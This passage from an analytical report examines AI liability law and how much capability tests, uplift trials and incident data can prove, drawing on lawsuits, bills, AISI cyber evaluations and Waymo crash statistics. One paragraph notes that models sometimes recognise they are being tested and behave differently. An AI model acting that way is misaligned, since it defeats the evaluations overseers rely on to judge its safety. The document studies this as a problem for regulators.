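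OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors" in its June 2026 proposal for a federal framework. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this principle leaves the important decisions open. A law would have to specify what standard of care applies, who can sue, and whether compliance gives immunity or merely counts as evidence of due care. She also criticises OpenAI's focus on "severe harms" because it might leave people with smaller but still significant injuries without a remedy.

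While tests are immature, treating compliance as evidence seems better than granting immunity. The developer could show the jury that it had passed the official test, and the plaintiff could answer that the developer knew the test was out of date. But the developer wouldn't know whether it was liable until the verdict. A legislature could compromise by presuming that a compliant developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise.

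### The first American cases

The first major lawsuits have concerned chatbots and vulnerable users, not cyberattacks or weapons. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* arose from the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become obsessed with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida let the case proceed and held that the chatbot was a product. Ramakrishnan cites a report that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, and other courts do not have to agree that it was a product.

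In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 allege that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn them of known dangers. Testing is central to the dispute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch it a day before a Google product. OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and blamed the teenager's "misuse" of the product.

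*ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, by Orlins, describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If that is true, a good test score from before release does little to answer the allegation, because the score estimates how the model was likely to treat users in general, not what OpenAI's systems had detected about this one. The case appeared to be still pending in early December 2026, with no verdict.

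Three more suits, which reached the San Francisco court in October 2026, include claims of negligence and product liability, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, filed one of them. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family alleges that OpenAI had the technical ability to flag dangerous conversations or restrict users and did not intervene. The family is using the developer's own capability to prevent harm as a ground for liability.

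### Liability clauses in American bills

California has already closed off one defence. A 2025 statute stops defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Hashim and colleagues report. This could help victims when an agent breaks into a computer system without anyone intending it to. The effect would depend on whether the final text covers purely financial losses and still lets developers defend themselves by proving they took care.

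Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act of March 2026 has broader liability provisions. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) says developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. People could claim for financial loss, reputational damage and psychological anguish as well as physical injury, so the draft would fill much of the gap in ordinary negligence law. Plaintiffs normally have to show that a safer design was available, but they would not need to if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable".

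The same draft would fine developers of advanced AI at least $1 million a day if they did not take part in mandatory federal evaluations. In the $500 million example, one day's fine would be ten times the cost of the test, so skipping the test would no longer save money. The draft had not been formally introduced when Barnes & Thornburg wrote about it in March.

Two other proposals in Congress take different approaches. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let plaintiffs prove a defect by circumstantial evidence. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, it would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. A company could then face claims for not running tests that nobody had expected it to run. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI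 bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies while overriding state AI laws. For people in states with strong laws, the value of that duty would depend on which state protections they lost.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union will soon have clearer rules than the United States. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

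An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, and businesses can't use it to claim for their own losses.

Claimants also get help with evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include evaluation results, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety requirements designed to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, a claimant who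 would otherwise find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link may only have to show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, and good test records are an obvious way to do so.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The standard is objective, so a developer that skipped a well-known test can't plead ignorance if the test would have revealed the defect. This removes much of the reward for ignorance in the $500 million example. Knowledge gained after release can also count if the product remains under the manufacturer's control, as may be the case for a model run on the manufacturer's own servers.

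The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. Negligence claims therefore still depend on the law of each member state. This matters most to businesses and to people with purely financial losses, since the product rules don't help them.

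### Where liability fails

Every liability rule depends on victims being able to identify who harmed them. In the $500 million example, strict liability encourages testing only if victims have more than a 60% chance of proving that the model caused the loss. If the chance were 50%, a developer that hadn't tested the model would expect to pay $0.25 million, less than the $0.3 million average cost of testing and acting on the result.

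Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make proof particularly hard. When a criminal uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer may have logs of what happened. When the criminal runs a downloaded copy, the victims may never learn which model it was. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release. He thinks negligence handles the problem better than strict liability, because a jury can treat the choice of an open release as careless. But that helps only victims who have traced the attack to the model. The attacker, the developer and the victim may also live in different countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars of responsible AI have paid much less attention to compensation for cross-border harm than to preventing it.

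Bankruptcy limits liability as well. A developer with assets of $100 million can't pay a $500 million judgment. In the example, strict liability would give a developer a financial reason to test only if it had more than $300 million to lose. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability for very large losses, since a company that takes enough care can escape paying altogether. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible loss of $200 billion and a choice of safety programmes:

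| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of the loss | Average damages a $5 billion company would pay under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, because cutting the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% saves $800 million on average for an extra $150 million. Under strict liability, the company would choose the basic programme, for a total of $60 million. Under a negligence rule, it would choose the advanced programme, for $50 million, if that were enough to avoid liability. These results support Ramakrishnan. But the comprehensive programme costs twice what the company would expect to pay in damages if it did nothing, so the threat of damages alone would not make it choose that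 programme under either rule.

The period after a disaster could be dangerous too. A developer that expects to go bankrupt has little more to lose, so it might gamble on an even riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (Harvard Law School, 2026) describes Weil's answer to bankruptcy, which includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Evaluations would then help insurers set premiums. Leaving aside its own costs and profit, an insurer covering the full $500 million would charge about $5 million for a model that had tested as dangerous and had no safeguard, and almost nothing for one that had passed a reliable test. Even a developer with few assets would therefore have a reason to test. But the worst disasters would exceed what any insurer could cover, and no payment could compensate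 the people who died in them.

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He would therefore have courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have turned out much worse. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million. Because the smaller accident has only a 1% chance of happening, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages when it did to make the developer bear that expected loss.

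Such an award would need a new legal basis, since *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, treats the limits on punitive damages as one of current law's two main failings. Someone would also have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such estimates apply as much to a jury as to a legislature, so Weil's remedy for catastrophic risk loses one of the main attractions of liability, which is that nobody has to rely on a forecast.

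In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also acknowledged that liability can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely incidents. If a model behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, a court would never have the chance to act. Companies might also learn to prevent the small incidents without making the large ones much less likely. Weil would therefore allow the punitive damages only where the cheapest way to reduce the smaller harm further would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A court applying that condition would need evidence about what causes both kinds of harm, and most of the evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened would have to come from tests.

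## Can a test show what an AI system is able to do?

People usually cite a test in court or before a regulator to show that a model can or can't do something dangerous. Tests are much better at showing that it can. An agent that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can do so, but one that fails may either lack the skill or have had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time.

Jo and Wilson describe a model from educational testing that helps show why a success can be stronger evidence than a failure. A test-taker who has every skill a task requires still fails with probability s (a "slip"), and one who lacks a skill still succeeds with probability g (a "guess"). Suppose a regulator puts the chance that an AI system has a capability at 50%. The testing was hasty, so s is 50%, and luck rarely helps, so g is 1%. A success moves the odds from even to 0.5/0.01, or 50 to 1. A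 failure moves them only to 0.5/0.99, leaving a 34% chance that the system has the capability.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a system that guesses has a 25% chance of being right, and a success raises the odds that the system has the ability only to 2 to 1. A single success is therefore strong evidence of the ability only if the system was very unlikely to succeed by luck, by having seen the answer or by exploiting a grading mistake. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that one correct output proves nothing about whether people can depend on an agent. Reliability matters to a hospital that wants to use the agent every day, but a criminal who can keep trying may need only one success.

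A model's failure on a test can prove little about later versions. Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's industrial simulation, Cooling Tower, without reaching the industrial controls, but a newer version of the model completed it in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The earlier version may really have been unable to complete it. But if a regulator had certified "Mythos Preview" as harmless to industrial systems after the first test, the certificate would have been wrong for the next version with the same name.

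### How much elicitation changes the result

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a test and what it could have scored with better elicitation. Researchers at AISI measured part of this gap by giving models far more tokens than usual and letting them submit answers repeatedly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report these average gains for six models from the larger token limits:

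| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | Larger limit | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
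| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large averages combine very different results from different models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Extra computation made almost no difference on HealthBench.

Feedback explains some of the variation. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points when they weren't. An agent attacking a computer network usually finds out at once whether a step has worked. A test that withholds this information, or allows only one try, may therefore understate the danger.

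Raising the token limit on a cyber test can improve a model's results enough to change a legal outcome. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed its 32-step company network attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. When the institute raised the limit on its shorter hacking exercises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability went from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. If a law set its capability threshold at 8 hours, the same models would cross it only with the higher limit. Cost is a weak reason to use the lower limit. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10, although a full evaluation needs many tasks and repeats.

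A test result can also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that organises how it plans, uses tools and checks its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on 139 general-assistant questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. One scaffold also had different web tools, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

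Some failures persist even when a model has more tokens to use. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget barely helped one model on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A regulator therefore needs a way to tell whether a model failed because it reached the limit of its ability or because it ran out of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues offer a simple way to check whether a model's score has nearly levelled off. They subtract the score at half the token limit from the score at the full limit, then divide by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. The result is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens at its current rate of improvement. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the result is about 10 points. They treat anything below 1 point as a sign that the score has nearly levelled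 off. By that measure, all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

A legislature could require developers to report this figure and refuse to treat a failure as evidence of inability while scores were still rising. But a score that has levelled off with one scaffold may rise again with another, so the law would also have to specify how much effort testers must make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that ties this effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. Under that standard, testers concerned about a lone criminal could stop much sooner than those concerned about a foreign intelligence service.

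### What a series of failures can rule out

Even with excellent elicitation, a few attempts prove little. If a model's true success rate is p and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p after n failures is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is a little high for small samples, giving 30% for ten attempts when the exact formula gives 26%.

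| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate compatible with the result | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 520 | 0.6% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, a tester could reasonably say that it succeeds at most 5% of the time. A criminal who could make 100 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. A law that accepts a test with no successes as proof of safety therefore has to specify how many real attempts that proof is meant to cover.

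These bounds assume independent attempts. Testers often write many prompts from a few templates, so a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 60 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 5% to roughly 9%. When a skilled tester sends 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply, Kaur counts the exchange as one trial.

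Companies seldom publish enough data for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both harmful results and tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers also count different things. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks on which a model had up to 30 tries. Without these details, a reported success rate of 0% is weak evidence in court.

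Full success is rare in attacks with several stages, so testers often start the agent at the beginning of each stage and see whether it can get through. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with four stages and ten failures at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that an agent making up to 169 attempts has at most a 1% chance of finishing. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only up to 10 attempts. The calculation assumes that the agent will do no better at any stage in real use than in the test.

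Testers can also miss a danger because they never thought of it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that has not yet appeared in testing. An older method estimates the same chance by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of test sessions. If 3,000 sessions produce 12 such kinds, the next session has about a 0.4% chance of producing a new one. This calculation is useful for ordinary faults, but it assumes that test sessions resemble real use, and attackers often behave unlike ordinary users.

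### When a clean result is good evidence

Kaur argues that clean results have some value. About 300 clean results can rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, but ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Existing public tests are therefore large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

The number of prompts a regulator needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is safe. The evidence must then shift the odds by a factor of 100. By Kaur's calculation, this takes 915 clean results when distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from 0.5%, and about 92,000 when distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000.

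A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones is often more useful than a larger test. Suppose a testing campaign draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it draws none from a particular model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, so a regulator who began at 50% should now estimate 10%. If the campaign instead drew harmful output from 85% of acceptable models, the same result would reduce the estimate only to 40%.

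To learn these rates, testers need a positive control, which is a model they already know has the capability. If their method can't detect the capability in that model, failing to detect it in a new model is little evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. A legislature could make that disclosure a condition of relying on a negative result.

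Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. A positive control may then make a test look more reliable than it is for the model being tested. Repeated failures are also weaker evidence of inability than the rule of three implies, because the same cause may affect every attempt. A success is still good evidence of ability, since behaving differently does not give a model skills it lacks.

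A law could still presume that a model lacks a capability if a well-designed test does not find it, but the regulator should be able to rebut that presumption, for example with signs that the model behaves differently outside tests. Tests of propensity call for the same caution, because a model that behaves well during testing may not continue to do so afterwards.

### Leaked and exhausted tests

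Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a test's questions or answers. The model can then score well from memory, so a high score is weaker evidence of ability. Saturation occurs when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so the test can no longer show which model is better or how far their abilities extend.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes both problems with one formula. A question's power to distinguish models is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z is how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, so questions that are too easy or too hard for every leading model do little to distinguish them. A fully leaked question does nothing to distinguish them. As models improve, the useful questions are increasingly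 the hardest ones, which only a few experts can write.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The difference could come from leaked answers, harder flaws or both. Either way, the perfect score was a reason to investigate and a poor guide to what the model could do with a new flaw. The best models also succeeded almost every time on the longest of AISI's own hacking exercises, which take a human expert up to 12 hours, so the institute could not precisely estimate the upper limit of their ability.

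Esposito and Zhang want testers to publish their procedures but keep live questions secret. Secrecy protects the test, but a developer that loses permission to release a model will want to know which questions the model failed. A court could let the developer's experts inspect the questions in confidence, as courts do with trade secrets.

A legislature that sets a pass mark for a capability test also chooses how to interpret the score. If two models each solve 60 of 100 problems, they are equally capable by a simple average, but item response theory can give them different ability estimates. This method, which comes from educational testing, weighs questions by how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. Neither method is always right, and Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which testers would record and justify such choices. The other side in a lawsuit could then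 challenge those specific choices.

### From the task to the threat

Even a valid score may not prove that a danger is real. In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve attempts put the true success rate above about 78% at 95% confidence, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the result.

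The test conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with automated protection but no security team responding to the attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

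In other respects, the test may have understated what the models can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI considers the results a minimum, and better tools or a human guide might improve them. Zero Energy therefore gives a lower bound on the models' skill under those conditions, but it doesn't establish how probable a successful attack is in the real world.

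Working out that probability takes several further steps. In an invented example, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into a company's network, a 20% chance of getting past the model's safeguards and a 30% chance of avoiding the security team. If these chances are independent and the model always completes its part of the attack, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. If 100 attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. Proving that a model is dangerous therefore requires evidence about attackers and defenders as well as the model.

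### What uplift trials add

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model, so they come closer to measuring a threat than tests of the model on tasks alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which would have filtered some answers.

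Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling genetic material and producing a virus, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need about 320 people in each group.

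Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also got further in most of the intermediate steps. An analysis done after the trial, which combined the tasks, estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

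*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks. The researchers tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

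The two studies used models from about the same period, so better models are unlikely to explain much of the difference. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice, which people don't get from reading a correct answer. Participants in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single language model. A regulator who relied only on the computer study could greatly overestimate how many novices would finish the laboratory work.

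But the laboratory trial could also understate the danger from a more skilled user. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full abilities. An uplift trial therefore has its own elicitation gap, which depends on the users' skill. Its result applies to people like the participants, while a benchmark may be closer to what an expert could obtain.

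Earlier trials were often too small to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024 that found no significant uplift, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts. A regulator who wants evidence of safety should choose the largest acceptable uplift before the trial and require the whole confidence interval to fall below it. If the limit were a doubling, the laboratory trial would not have met it, because its interval extends to 2.62.

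### Which results can support which legal decisions

European law already gives evaluations legal weight without settling these questions. El Filali and Bedar point out that the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but leaves providers to decide much of what that means technically. The evidence above supports using different results for different purposes.

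| Test result | As a reason for closer scrutiny | As proof of danger | As proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated success on a realistic task | Strong | Strong for capability, but incomplete for actual harm | None |
| High score on an old public benchmark | Moderate | Weak, because the answers may have leaked | None |
| Failure in a few short attempts | None by itself | None | Very weak |
| Failure in many independent attempts, after scores have levelled off and with a successful positive control | None by itself | None | Moderate, for that version and those methods |
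| Clear benefit in an uplift trial | Strong | Strong for similar users and tasks | None |
| No significant benefit in an uplift trial | Depends on the confidence interval | Weak | Moderate if the interval excludes a dangerous benefit |

Weak evidence can justify scrutinizing an AI system, because a mistake leads to little more than another round of tests. A ban requires a demonstrated capability and evidence that someone could use it to cause serious harm.

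A regulator can act with confidence on a repeated success, which supports the evidence-first view in one respect. But the absence of a success is often weak evidence that no danger exists, and this supports the anticipatory view. The dispute is largely about how often good tests miss a capability, which researchers could measure. They could give independent testers a mixture of models, some with a known dangerous capability, without saying which ones have it. The share of those dangerous models that the testers missed would estimate m, the failure rate on which the value of a conditional rule depends.

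Developers could keep copies of models that passed their tests and let outsiders retest them a year later with better tools. If the retests rarely found capabilities that the first tests missed, courts and regulators could give passing results more weight. For biological risks, researchers would need to run benchmarks and uplift trials on the same tasks with several generations of models, to see whether higher benchmark scores predict that more people complete the tasks with a model's help.

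If good tests often miss dangerous capabilities, lawmakers have reason to require some safeguards whenever testers can't rule one out.

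## What observed failures and incident reports can tell a regulator

Tests show a regulator what a system did under conditions the testers chose. Ordinary use exposes the system to conditions no tester thought of, and nobody can dismiss a failure that has already happened as speculation. But a list of failures doesn't show how often a system fails unless someone also counts the occasions on which it could have failed. For driverless cars, that count is available as the number of miles driven.

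### Counting crashes against miles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules, which apply to 106 named companies. A company has five days to report a driverless-car crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It has until the middle of the next month to report most other crashes that damage property. The deadline runs from when the company hears of an alleged crash, even from a newspaper, whether or not it has checked the facts.

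NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without personal details or trade secrets. It compares them with police reports, complaints and news stories, and can investigate further. The agency describes the reporting system as an early warning of defects. NHTSA does not collect mileage, and it declined to require reports of near misses because doing so would add to companies' paperwork.

Crash counts can mislead a regulator who doesn't know how many miles each company drove. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that vehicles from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. That is 94% of the crashes, but a company that drove 94% of the miles would have the same share if its cars crashed as often per mile as everyone else's.

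The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, tried to compare driverless-car companies but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 in which the automation was switched on. The researchers judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Cruise had 50 of the more serious crashes and Zoox had 10, but without their mileage, nobody outside those companies could tell whether their cars were safer than human drivers.

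Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), accepted that the cars were safer "on a limited scale" but thought the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

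### How many safe miles are enough

Ten years earlier, two researchers at the RAND research institute had calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A tester who wants confidence C that the cars' chance of driving a mile without a death is at least R needs

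n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

miles without a death. With R = 0.9999999891 and C = 95%, n is about 275 million. This is the rule of three applied to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

That minimum assumes the cars never kill anyone. If they kill people at about the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, researchers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They wanted regulators to write rules that could change as evidence accumulated.

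By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the RAND minimum. The company's main result is that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). According to Waymo's data, its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers.

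A difference of that size is not due to chance. The comparison's most debatable assumption is that police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes. Without that correction, the human benchmark would fall to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer.

The evidence about deaths is thinner. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately. The RAND minimum also applies only if there are no deaths. *Data*, an article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The human death rate includes crashes involving blameless drivers, so this death should count even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong. RAND's method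 requires about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with a benchmark prediction of 58. A regulator could therefore state with confidence that the cars injure fewer people on the streets where they have driven. The regulator could also reasonably expect them to kill fewer people, but that expectation depends partly on the injury finding, which is indirect evidence about deaths.

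### What a good average leaves out

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of a California freeway that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo responded that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, according to the Associated Press report *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

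Waymo had already tried to fix the fault. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeway rides began resuming in late July, and within months Waymo cars were entering closed lanes again.

The ban can be justified even if the 82% figure is accurate. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the figure doesn't describe the roads that the ban covers. An average also gives little weight to rare situations. For example, a hypothetical car might have 85% fewer crashes than human drivers on 999 miles out of every 1,000, but 30 times as many on the remaining mile, which runs past roadworks. If human drivers crash equally often on both kinds of road, the car's overall rate is 0.999 × 0.15 + 0.001 × 30, or about 0.18 of the human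 rate, which is still 82% fewer crashes.

Crash statistics leave out failures that happen to hurt nobody. NHTSA's data for Phoenix contained no incidents involving freeway construction, according to *Data*, even though Waymo had paused its freeway service there to fix that problem. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that companies can use aggregate safety figures as public relations that play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

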